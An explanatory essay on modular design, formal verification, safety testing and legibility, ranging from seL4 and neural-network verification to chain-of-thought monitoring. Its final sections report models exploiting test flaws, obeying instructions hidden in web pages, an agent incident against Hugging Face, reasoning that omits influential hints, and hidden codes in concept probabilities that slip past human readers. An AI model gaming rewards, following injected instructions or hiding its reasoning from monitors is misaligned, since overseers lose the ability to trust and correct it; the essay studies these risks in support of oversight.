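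Suppose an estate agent's model predicts the price of a home as £3,000 for each square metre plus £10,000 for each room. On average, the homes have one extra room for every 20 extra square metres. If the agent stops recording rooms and retrains the model, the price per square metre rises to about £3,500, because floor area now also stands in for the number of rooms. The weight on floor area has changed by a sixth, although nobody edited it directly. In a model with thousands of inputs, removing one can change the weights of many others.

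A boundary between two models doesn't prevent this. The courier's second part learned to compensate for the first part's mistakes, so correcting the distances made the predicted times worse. Sculley and colleagues also warn about people who use a model's output without telling its makers. A marketing team might send an offer to everyone whose score is above 0.8. If the makers later improve the model in a way that lowers all the scores, the team will send far fewer offers and may not find out why.

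Separate models still make some repairs easier. In a voice assistant built as a cascade, developers can replace the speech synthesiser without retraining the language model, although they should test the complete assistant afterwards. In an end-to-end model, the same weights contribute to many behaviours, so training the model to pronounce a name correctly could also affect how it answers questions. Developers therefore have to test many other behaviours as well as the pronunciation.

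### When to start dividing

A design that is cheap to change later may cost more at the start. Beck (2009), the programmer who developed Extreme Programming, compares modular software with "connected" software, in which every part can easily use every other. The first feature costs less to build in connected software because everything the programmer needs is already available, but later features cost more because they are likely to interact with the earlier ones. Modular software costs more at first, but the cost of each new feature stays roughly constant.

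Suppose each feature takes five days to add in the modular version. In the connected version, it takes two days, plus half a day for each feature that already exists. The seventh feature takes five days in both, but the connected version takes less time in total until the thirteenth, when both have taken 65 days. If the company abandons the project after five features, choosing the modular version would have wasted ten days.

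Beck therefore recommends starting with connected software while a new business is still finding out what customers want, and switching to modular design when the product begins to grow. By then the programmers also know more about where the boundaries between modules should go. He offers this as a way of thinking and gives no data. The switch takes work, and a company with many new customers may keep postponing it.

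Clayton Christensen, who developed the theory of disruptive innovation, argued that companies with integrated designs lead an industry while its products aren't yet good enough for most customers, because they can adjust every part to improve performance. Once products are good enough, in his view, customers care more about price, choice and quick delivery. The performance lost at the interfaces then no longer matters much, and makers of modular products take the lead.

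The personal computer is a counterexample. IBM's modular machine won the market in 1981, when personal computers were slow and had little memory, and customers kept buying faster ones for decades. Conversely, Apple moved to a more integrated design after laptops had been fast enough for most office work for years. In 2020, it began replacing the Intel processors in its Macs with chips it designed itself, which combine the processor and graphics and let them share one pool of memory.

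The theory can explain any outcome if people decide what counts as "good enough" after seeing which design won. For example, a defender of the theory could say that battery life still wasn't good enough in 2020, and may be right. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure beforehand what customers would pay for better performance, then check which design gained market share.

### Does AI-written code change the balance?

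AI models that write code can greatly reduce the work of making the changes Parnas considered. If someone wants to change how the index program packs characters, a coding model can rewrite every module in minutes. Confining the change to one module then saves much less work than it did in 1972.

But someone still has to check that the rewritten modules work, and redo any proofs that relied on the old ones. The more modules a change touches, the more there is to check. If a model can write code much faster than people can review it, limiting how far a change can spread may become more valuable.

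The option formula also suggests that modularity is worth more when code is cheaper to write. Dividing a product into 25 independent modules adds 4 × Q(k) × σ to its value, before subtracting the cost of interfaces. The gain is 1.6σ with one version of each module (k = 1), and 7.9σ if AI makes it affordable to try 25 versions (k = 25). The company would need tests that can identify the best version of each module, because otherwise it would just have more code to review.

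There is little direct evidence on whether modular code helps AI coders. Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that they need it for much the same reasons as human coders. He cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that studies AI capabilities, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on real software. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. One developer complained that the tool made "weird changes in other parts of the code", and another thought that its failures depended heavily on the size of the file. These comments suggest that coupling and large files caused trouble, but the trial didn't compare modular code with tightly coupled code. The tools also date from early 2025, and coding models have improved a great deal since.

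Jackson goes further than information hiding and proposes removing even the calls between modules. In ordinary code for booking a restaurant table, the booking module might call the availability module to find a free table and mark it as taken. In his design, neither module refers to the other. Under a separate rule, when a customer asks for a table, the program finds a free one, records the booking, and marks the table as taken. A programmer can then replace either module without editing the other, and read in one place how they work together.

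He tested this on a standard web application exercise. A language model wrote all the modules in one attempt, but needed several attempts to write the rules that connect them. He explains that the modules do familiar jobs, such as checking passwords, while the rules are specific to each application. A class of 75 students, most of whom had no web programming experience, also learned the method in two weeks and used AI to write the code for their projects. He doesn't compare either result with conventional code, so the results show only that the method is workable.

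If connecting the modules remains the difficult part, AI will reduce the effort of making new versions faster than it reduces the effort of combining them. The best number of modules would then depend mostly on how much effort interfaces and joint tests take. Researchers could measure this by having the same coding model make the same series of changes to a modular and a tightly coupled version of a program, and counting how many changes break something else.

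## Testing, proving and containing failures

Tests show how a system behaves on the inputs tried, while a proof can cover every input. But proving a property of a large system takes so much work that engineers usually have to divide the system up. In *compositional verification*, they prove properties of each part separately, then use these to prove a property of the whole system. If they later replace a part, they only have to prove that the new one has the properties they proved for the old one.

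### Proving two parts separately

Suppose a tank holds 100 litres of water and starts empty. Once a second, a controller reads the water level from a sensor. If the reading is 90 litres or less, the controller opens a valve for one second, which adds at most 5 litres. Two engineers want to prove that the tank never overflows. Each writes down what their own part guarantees and what it assumes about the other:

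- *Sensor*: if the level is at most 98 litres, the reading is within 2 litres of it. (Above 98, the float can jam.)
- *Controller*: if the reading is within 2 litres of the level, and the level is at most 97 litres now, it will be at most 97 a second later.

The controller's engineer can prove this guarantee without knowing how the sensor works. The valve opens only when the reading is 90 or less. The true level is then at most 92, so it ends the second at 97 or less. If the valve stays closed, the level doesn't rise.

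Computer scientists call this *assume–guarantee reasoning*. The sensor is accurate only if the controller keeps the level down, and the controller needs accurate readings to do that. The reasoning avoids circularity because the tank starts empty, so the first reading is accurate. That reading lets the controller keep the level at 97 or below for the next second, which makes the next reading accurate too, and the same argument applies to every later second.

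Testing each part separately can also take far less work than testing the whole system, because each new part multiplies the number of joint states but only adds to the number of separate ones. Suppose a system has ten parts, each with 1,000 possible states. The whole system then has 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, joint states, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 30 trillion years. Checking each part alone means checking 10 × 1,000, or 10,000, states.

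Automatic tools avoid examining many of the joint states, but *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2021) still lists this "state-space explosion" as a weakness of model checking, in which a program searches through a system's states. The alternative it describes is theorem proving, in which people construct a proof and a computer checks each step. Theorem proving can handle even infinitely many states, but it takes a lot of labour.

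The saving also depends on the interface. If the controller's proof depended on exactly which of 1,000 states the sensor was in, the engineer might have to check a million pairs of states. Someone has to find assumptions that are weak enough for one component to meet and strong enough for the other to rely on, which can be the hardest part of the proof.

### A kernel with a proof

The best-known proof about working software concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the program that controls the machine's memory and processor and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the assembly and the code that starts the machine. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each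 line of code it covered. Designing, writing and proving the kernel took about 25 person-years, including research on new tools.

According to 2009 slides from NICTA, the Australian research centre where the group worked, testing had found 16 bugs and verification found about 460 more. About 160 of those were in the C code, 150 in the design, and 150 in the specification. So about a third were in the specification, which the engineers were using to judge the code.

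NICTA estimated that verifying another similar kernel would take six person-years, compared with four to six to build one without a proof. It also compared the project's $6 million cost with $87 million for a demanding security certificate, but the $87 million is only a rough estimate based on a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code.

The proof didn't make the kernel slow. In 2009, seL4 could send a message from one program to another in 224 processor cycles. A comparable unverified kernel on the same hardware took 206 cycles with hand-written assembly code and 756 with ordinary C. seL4's proof didn't yet cover the fast route for messages, but *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a later proof that does, along with proofs about access control and the kernel's machine code. The project's own *Fact Sheet* now claims that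 seL4 is 2 to 10 times as fast as comparable systems, which it doesn't name, that nobody has found a violation of a proved property since 2009, and that the proofs run to 1.3 million lines.

Changing the kernel can require a lot of new proof work. The developers built a simple new function from existing ones in a day and updated the proof in less than a week. But when they changed how programs reply to messages, re-verification took about a person-year, even though less than 5% of the code changed. *Securing Systems via Design and Proof*, a set of lecture slides, uses this change, whose re-verification took 17% of the original proof effort, to illustrate the burden of re-proving software as it changes.

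Chlipala (2015), in *From Network Interface to Multithreaded Web Applications*, attributes this kind of extra work to the structure of the proof. The seL4 proof relies on *global invariants*, statements about the whole system that must remain true after every operation. The new replies created and deleted permissions dynamically, which broke invariants that many other operations relied on. A kernel's proof can therefore be much less modular than its code.

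### Thirty-seven layers

Gu, Koenig and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers*, divided both the code and the correctness proofs of their kernels into layers. They proved that each layer's code, running on the interface below, behaves exactly as the interface above describes. The proof for the next layer up then uses only that interface. Their most realistic kernel has 37 layers and can run a version of Linux as a guest.

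One layer might store a queue of waiting programs as records that point to each other. The layer above can describe the same queue as a plain list, so people working on higher layers don't have to reason about pointers. Layers like these divide the big step from machine code to a convenient description into many small ones.

The interfaces have to be much more complete than usual. An ordinary specification might require only that any answer a program returns is correct. A program that runs forever meets this specification, so anyone relying on it would have to read the code to find out whether it finishes. Gu and colleagues require *deep specifications*, which are complete enough that any program using the layer behaves the same with every correct implementation.

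They also explain why layers are easier to combine than modules in general. Suppose one module keeps a list of customers in alphabetical order so that it can search quickly, and another adds new customers to the end of the same list. Each meets its own specification, but a program that uses both will soon fail to find some customers. In a layered design, the second module must either use the sorted list's interface, which keeps the list in order, or sit below it, where the engineer who writes the sorting layer has to account for how the second module adds customers.

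Gu and colleagues developed the 37-layer kernel in less than one person-year, which shows that dividing a kernel's proof into many layers is practical. The 25-fold difference in effort between this kernel and seL4 doesn't measure how much work layers save, because the two kernels do different things and seL4's total includes years of work on tools. Gu and colleagues could also adapt an existing compiler that came with its own proof.

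### Which specifications people still have to trust

A proof is only as useful as the specification it uses, and 37 layers need many specifications, but people don't have to trust most of them. *Techniques for Foundational End-to-End Verification of Systems Stacks* (Gruetter, 2025), a doctoral thesis that Chlipala supervised, explains that when engineers link the proofs of adjacent parts, the final theorem mentions only the top and bottom specifications. A mistake in an inner specification therefore can't make that theorem false.

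The tank example shows why. Suppose someone had specified that the sensor is accurate to within 20 litres instead of 2. The sensor's proof would succeed, but the controller's would fail. With 0.2 litres, the reverse would happen. If both proofs succeed, the tank won't overflow, even if nobody considers whether 2 litres is the right figure. People only have to check that "never overflows" is what they want and that the description of the float and the valve is accurate.

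Modular proof and an end-to-end guarantee therefore work well together. The modules let people divide the work, and linking their proofs means that nobody has to trust the inner interfaces to be correct. Gruetter's examples include a small embedded system whose proof covers both the program and the processor that runs it. The specification of the processor's instructions, the interface between software and hardware, doesn't appear in the final theorem.

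Appel (2016), in *Modular Verification for Computer Security*, describes how four people proved the security of a widely used program that authenticates messages. Two showed that the C code follows the published standards, a third proved that the mathematical method is secure, and the fourth showed that the standards describe that method. They hardly needed to communicate except about the specifications where their proofs met, and the person who worked on probability never had to reason about C.

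Combining two proofs removes the specification between them only if both proofs use the same one. Appel recounts that the seL4 team tried to connect its proof to CompCert, a compiler that had also been proved correct. The two projects used different proof software and might have interpreted C differently in some cases, so the combined system could be wrong even if both proofs were right. The team decided to check the output of an ordinary compiler instead.

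Some parts can also have much weaker guarantees than others. Chlipala verified a server that coordinates the components of a robot. He proved that the code that switches between tasks does exactly what it should, but for the application he proved only that its data structures keep their proper form. The theorem that combines these proofs covers about 500,000 lines of assembly code, but it assumes that the underlying network software works correctly, and it wouldn't rule out a server that sends a robot the wrong address.

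### What tools can prove about neural networks

A trained neural network also has layers, but nobody has written a specification of what each one should compute. Most verification tools therefore check a single property of the whole network. The usual one is *local robustness*, which means that changing each pixel of a particular picture by at most a small amount ε never changes the network's answer.

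The method that needs the least computation works layer by layer, passing on only the range of values each unit can take. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example of how this loses information. Let x₁ and x₂ be between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds them. The sum is 2x₁, which is between −2 and 2. But a tool that receives only the range of each y, −2 to 2, can only bound the sum between −4 and 4, because the ranges alone don't rule out y₁ and y₂ both being 2.

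This error grows with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used simple ranges for some of the inner layers of several small networks. The final limits hardly changed for the shallowest network, but they moved by more than 700 for the deepest. They were still valid but far too loose to prove anything useful. Better methods carry formulas through all the layers back to the original input, so verification has to cross the boundaries between them. These methods need much more memory.

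Even they can leave a question undecided. A tool can then split the problem into cases by whether each unit is on or off, but the number of cases can double with each unit. For the most common type of network, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

An annual competition tests tools for verifying neural networks. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and eleven in 2026. The tools didn't solve all of the problems described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

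| Network | Size | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 units | advice is acceptable over a range of positions and speeds |
| Text filter | 128 hidden units | reworded versions of a sentence stay in the same class |
| Image transformers | 2 or 3 layers | label survives changes of 1/255 per pixel value |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

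Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. Some networks in the 2026 competition were image classifiers trained so that tools could prove their robustness. One classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, but a leading tool could prove that it was both correct and robust to changes of 2/255 on only 66.0%. A wider version was correct on 85.4%, but the proved share fell to 60.3%, partly because the tool ran out of time on 14.3%. When the allowed change was four times as large, a network of the first design was correct on 57.2%, and the proved share was 35.5%.

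Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence, although the winner did so only once while solving 3,164 problems. The organisers want the tools to eventually produce proofs that another program can check, as the proof software for kernels already does.

The properties themselves are narrow. Aircraft positions and speeds have a physical meaning, so engineers can specify what a collision-avoidance network should do in a whole region of the sky, but nobody can specify which of all possible pictures contain a pedestrian. A proof that small changes to 1,000 photographs don't affect a network's output doesn't show what the network will do with a new photograph.

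Language models are even harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens. In the worst case, a verifier that can only try inputs and look at the outputs would have to try them all. The paper concludes that practical verification has to restrict the inputs to a set whose structure the verifier can use.

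Some recent proofs cover very large language models, but they show only that a model computed an answer correctly, not that the answer is true or safe. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) presents a method that lets a customer check whether the advertised model produced an answer, for models with up to 70 billion parameters. To reduce the work, it proves only a sample of the computation. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) divides such a proof by layer, because a single proof for even a small model with 124 million parameters would involve more than a billion constraints. Dividing the proof this way is a form of compositional verification, and it is possible because each layer's arithmetic has an exact specification.

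### Testing for very rare failures

When nobody can prove that a system is safe, its builders have to rely on tests. To be 95% confident that it fails less than a fraction ε of the time, they need about 3/ε independent tests without a failure. For a limit of one failure per billion hours of driving, they need about three billion hours without a failure.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argue that a modular design can avoid this. Both worked for Mobileye, which sells driving technology, so they had a commercial interest in the question. They accept that testing any system as a whole takes on the order of 1/ε examples. But if an accident happens only when several safeguards fail at once, such as a camera system and a radar system that both look for other vehicles, builders can test each safeguard separately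 and multiply the failure rates.

The safeguards don't have to be perfectly independent. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be their failure rates, and suppose that the failure of some safeguards makes another's failure at most c times as likely. Then

P(all three fail) ≤ c³ · p₁ · p₂ · p₃.

If each of the three fails once in a million and c is 1.1, the limit is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. About four million examples without a failure can support all three individual rates with 95% confidence. Testing the combination directly to the same standard would take about two billion billion such examples.

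But those four million examples contain hardly any information about c. To check that the second safeguard still fails only about once in a million times after the first has failed, the builders would need about three million failures of the first, which would take roughly three trillion examples at one failure per million. Most of the apparent reduction in testing therefore comes from an assumption that the builders can't check with those tests.

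Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend a similar assumption for a single detector. They argue that a detector is less likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than one elsewhere, because dangerous vehicles are close and easy to see, and unusual vehicles are more often at the side of the road. This is reasonable if the detector isn't used to control the car. But if it is, the car won't brake for a vehicle the detector has missed, so vehicles that are hard to detect could end up in dangerous positions more often than others.

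They also write that this argument doesn't apply to an end-to-end system. That is true of a single network on its own. But the benefit comes from having safeguards that rarely fail together, so an end-to-end driving system with a separate emergency brake could get some of it too.

### Safeguards that fail together

Some engineers proposed making software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether programs written this way fail independently. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and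 compared their answers with those of a reference program.

Even the worst program was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs' failures had been independent, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. They did so 1,255 times, about ten times as often.

People who work separately can still find the same cases difficult. Suppose one moment in 1,000 is foggy. In fog, each of the three safeguards fails once in every 1,000 moments, independently of the others, and none fails in clear weather. Each then has an overall failure rate of one in a million. If their failures were independent across all weather, all three would fail together at a rate of 10⁻¹⁸. But they fail together once in every billion foggy moments, so the actual rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁹, or 10⁻¹², which is a million times as high.

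A shared cause is worse. If each safeguard fails once in a million moments, and 1% of those failures come from something that disables all three, such as a power cut, they fail together at least once in 100 million moments. The table shows how much the joint failure rate depends on what is assumed about how their failures are related.

| Assumption about the three safeguards | Joint failure rate |
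|---|---|
| Nearly independent (c = 1.1) | at most 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Failures up to ten times as likely after another failure (c = 10) | at most 10⁻¹⁵ |
| All failures happen in fog, one moment in 1,000 | 10⁻¹² |
| 1% of failures have a cause that disables all three | about 10⁻⁸ |

Even in the last case, three safeguards are about 100 times as safe as one. The experiment therefore casts much more doubt on the figure of 10⁻¹⁸ than on the value of backups. Also, students wrote all 27 programs from one specification. A camera and a radar rely on different physics, so their failures may have less in common than those of such similar programs, although the two sensors may still share a power supply, a mounting bracket, or the software that combines their results.

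### Containing a fault

Another approach is to accept that some parts will fail and limit the damage they can do. Operating systems do this by keeping each program's data separate. The fastest version of Google's online shop gives up this protection by merging its services.

Containment changes which code people have to trust. Appel explains that a kernel exists to stop one component's bugs from spreading to others, so it has to be correct, not merely free of crashes. A kernel that never crashes still fails at this if it occasionally gives one program access to another's memory.

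The experimental web browser Quark shows how much work containment can save. *Securing Systems via Design and Proof* reports that Quark displays web pages with about a million lines of existing, unverified code. Each tab runs in its own *sandbox*, which blocks direct access to the network, the disk and the screen, so the tab has to send its requests to a 900-line kernel. The developers proved security properties of that kernel alone, including that one tab can't interfere with how the kernel treats another and that the address bar always shows the right site. The proof took 4,500 lines, whereas verifying all the code would have been impractical.

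*Securing Systems via Design and Proof* also notes that its proof assumes the sandbox and the operating system work correctly, and doesn't show that the kernel will eventually answer every request. Adding support for cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a visitor, took more than a month even though most of the pieces already existed.

A small verified part could similarly guard a neural network. Ladner and colleagues suggest using verified text filters like the one in the competition to screen the input to larger language systems. But the guard can only enforce rules that someone can write down, so Quark can stop a site from reading another site's cookies but not from giving bad medical advice.

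### Accidents in which every part works

Containment and backups protect against parts that fail, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small events can also combine into a disaster before anyone understands what is happening. This can occur in a system whose parts interact in many unplanned ways and where one event quickly leads to the next. Adding safeguards can increase the risk, because each one adds interactions. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

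Leveson went further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), arguing that accidents can happen even when every part does what its specification requires. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the sensors on its legs produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, as engineers knew they could. The software then registered a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The software requirements didn't describe the false signals.

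An assume–guarantee proof might have prevented this accident. The software relied on the assumption that a sensor signal meant contact with the ground. An accurate specification of the sensor wouldn't have guaranteed that, so the proofs for the software and the sensor wouldn't have fitted together. But this works only if the specification includes how the sensor behaves while the legs unfold. If engineers leave an interaction out of a component's specification, or a danger out of the whole system's, the system can still fail even though the proof is valid.

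Removing the boundaries between modules doesn't remove the interactions either. An end-to-end system trained on many landings might learn to ignore the false signal if the signal appeared in the training data. If it didn't, engineers would have no interface to inspect for the missing assumption.

Leveson's objection also applies to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's calculation. To get their limit for a complete car, they add up the failure rates of its modules, double the total, and add the chance of an accident when every module works. They say this last term covers events beyond the builders' control, such as a tyre exploding, and assume it is close to zero. But it also includes accidents like the lander's. If this term is one in 100 million, reducing the modules' joint failure rate to 10⁻¹⁸ makes almost no difference to the limit. Tests of separate modules can't measure this term, so the builders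 would again need on the order of 1/ε tests of the whole car.

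## Readable intermediate steps in AI systems

When people can neither prove that an AI system is safe nor test it enough, they can still try to follow how it reaches its answers. *Legibility* is the degree to which a person or a checking tool can follow what a system does and why. Modular systems are often more legible because people can inspect what the modules pass to each other, but a system can have either property without the other.

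Suppose one network turns an X-ray into 1,000 numbers, and a second network turns those numbers into a diagnosis. Engineers can work on each network separately, but a doctor can't tell what any of the numbers means. Conversely, a language model trained end to end can write out its working before it answers a maths question.

### Decoupled code that is hard to read

Ordinary software can also become harder to read as it becomes more modular. Jackson (2026), in *modularity in software*, gives the example of a blog. The code for posts often refers directly to the code for comments, so a change to one can break the other. Programmers sometimes remove this dependency with a *factory*, an extra piece of code that creates objects for other modules. The post module then deals only with a general "annotation factory", and a "comment factory" behind it supplies the comments. Jackson considers the resulting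 code much harder to read. Someone who wants to know what happens to the comments when a user deletes a post may have to read four pieces of code instead of two.

Meng and Jackson (2025), in *What You See Is What It Does*, call software legible if its code corresponds directly to the behaviour people observe. They propose using separate rules, like the one Jackson uses for restaurant bookings. For example, one rule deletes the comments on a post when a user deletes the post, so a reader can find that behaviour in one place. Jackson's slides illustrate the problem but don't measure it. A simple test would be to time programmers as they work out what each version does.

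### Named concepts between the picture and the answer

In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced *concept bottleneck models*, which put a readable interface between two parts of an image network. The first part predicts named concepts from a picture, such as the colour of a bird's wings and the shape of its beak. The second part predicts the species using only those concepts. If the first part predicts brown for a red wing, a person can correct the colour and rerun the second part.

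People have to label the concepts in many pictures to train the model, and its second part can't use anything missing from the list of concepts. The bottleneck models were somewhat less accurate than an ordinary network in the bird experiment, but did about as well as one in another experiment on knee X-rays. Later versions reduced the labelling work by having a language model suggest the concepts and another model label them, although those labels can be wrong too.

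Researchers also found that the concepts could carry hidden information. The first part usually passes on probabilities, and joint training can teach it to use them as a code. For example, it might report "red wing" with a probability of 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another, although both have red wings. The second part can then tell the species apart by the second decimal place, while a person sees only two birds with red wings. Passing on a plain yes or no would remove most of this hidden information, but it would also remove real uncertainty, which let the language model correct "sheep" to "ship".

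### Networks with few connections

A concept bottleneck makes one interface readable but leaves the rest of the network as it was. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole inside of a language model easier to follow. They trained *transformers*, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. A penalty on connections had similarly produced modules in the 2013 experiment on evolving networks.

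They trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units and connections that could do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

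The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. A later step finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. For example, a short, simple list with one open bracket in 10 tokens would average 0.1, while a long list within a list with two in 40 would average only 0.05, even though it needs two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause the model to make mistakes, and they did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Reading the circuit therefore revealed a fault that tests on short lists would have missed.

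But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading models. They explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

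A less compute-intensive use of sparse models might be to explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. They tried this on only two tasks and describe the results as preliminary.

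### Why written reasoning is informative

*Reasoning models* write a *chain of thought*, text in which they work through a problem before answering. These readable steps usually improve the answers. In one comparison, a small model that answered arithmetic problems directly got 30% right, and a version trained to write out its working got 59%. Writing the steps takes more computing time, because the model has to run once for each token and many reasoning models write thousands of tokens per question.

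*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this text can reveal how a model reaches its answer. Within a transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so to use a result from a high layer in a low layer, the model has to write a token and then read it. A model with 40 layers can therefore do at most 40 layers of processing in a row, and any longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. Because models first learn from human writing, they mostly use words with their usual meanings. They also tend to write out their reasoning on easier problems, even when they don't need to.

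A second model can read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues cite cases in which models explicitly wrote in their reasoning that they were exploiting a flaw in a test or following instructions hidden in a web page. The reasoning can also help after an incident. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told *Fortune* that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

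### What the text leaves out

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is complete by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a claim that an expert favours answer C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether the reasoning acknowledges this. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Young cites earlier research that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

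These rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In a rough keyword count, acknowledgements also appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will miss most of them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. Suppose a hint leads a model to consider answer C, and the model then finds a sound argument for it. The text may describe that argument accurately and omit only why the model considered C. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect, so counting mentions can understate or overstate how faithful the reasoning is. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes a more direct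 test that restarts the reasoning many times from different sentences to find where the hint begins to change the answers.

How often a model acknowledges a hint can also depend on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, low acknowledgment rates on harmless hints exaggerate how often a monitor would miss something dangerous. However, that result comes from a single model, and a model trying to avoid detection might behave differently.

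*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates two requirements. The text must have legibility, meaning a reader can follow it, and coverage, meaning it contains the reasoning that leads to the answer. The hint experiments mostly reveal gaps in coverage, since the models write clear sentences.

### The case for preserving it

Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, accept that the text is incomplete. They argue that it still lets monitors catch some misbehaviour that other methods miss, and that developers could lose this advantage unintentionally.

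As developers do more training that rewards only correct answers, there is a risk that models will stop reasoning in ordinary language, because there is less pressure on them to keep using it. Labels for intermediate steps can make training much easier, but if models are rewarded for how their steps look, they may learn to write steps that score well and have little to do with how they find the answer. Even a grader that sees only the final answer can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Developers might also adopt designs that can reason at length without writing anything.

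Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how easy their models are to monitor, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. But they think a small loss of monitorability could be justified, for example if supervising the reasoning steps made a model behave much better.

### Reasoning in vectors

When a language model writes a token, it discards most of what it has just computed. The last layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, produces a list of 768 numbers, called a vector, which the model uses to choose one of about 50,000 tokens. That choice carries at most log₂ 50,000, or about 16 bits, while the vector could hold up to 12,288 bits if each number takes 16. *Latent reasoning* models feed the vector straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, and write text only for the final answer.

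*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) compares two such methods, Coconut and CODI, with ordinary written reasoning. The latent models used six vectors per question. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B, the larger of the two base models tested, with the average number of tokens and vectors in brackets.

| How the model reasons | Arithmetic problems | Logic problems |
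|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 30.1% (4) | 87.8% (9) |
| In text | 59.4% (30) | 95.2% (43) |
| In vectors, with Coconut | 35.7% (10) | 97.6% (15) |
| In vectors, with CODI | 56.0% (13) | 99.0% (18) |

The vectors cut the number of steps by more than half, and they also seemed to improve accuracy on the logic problems. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed the vectors, the models still gave almost the same answers to those problems. They then trained models that could answer directly, with written reasoning or with vectors, so that all three methods benefited from the same training data. On logic, scores with vectors were within 0.4 percentage points of scores for answering directly, so the apparent advantage probably came from the training and not from reasoning in vectors. On arithmetic, the models did use their vectors, but written reasoning scored 3.5 to 29.3 points higher.

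Researchers can read a vector indirectly by looking up which tokens it most resembles. When a model correctly calculated how long someone spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found 30, then 40, then 70 in its vectors, which are the steps a person would write. Among correctly answered arithmetic problems, they recovered the expected working between 65% and 93% of the time, depending on the model.

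That search was easier because the researchers already knew the correct steps. When they searched without knowing them, they could find and verify a chain of steps for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones. The method would therefore help least in investigating a failure, because the investigator would have a wrong answer and no list of expected steps.

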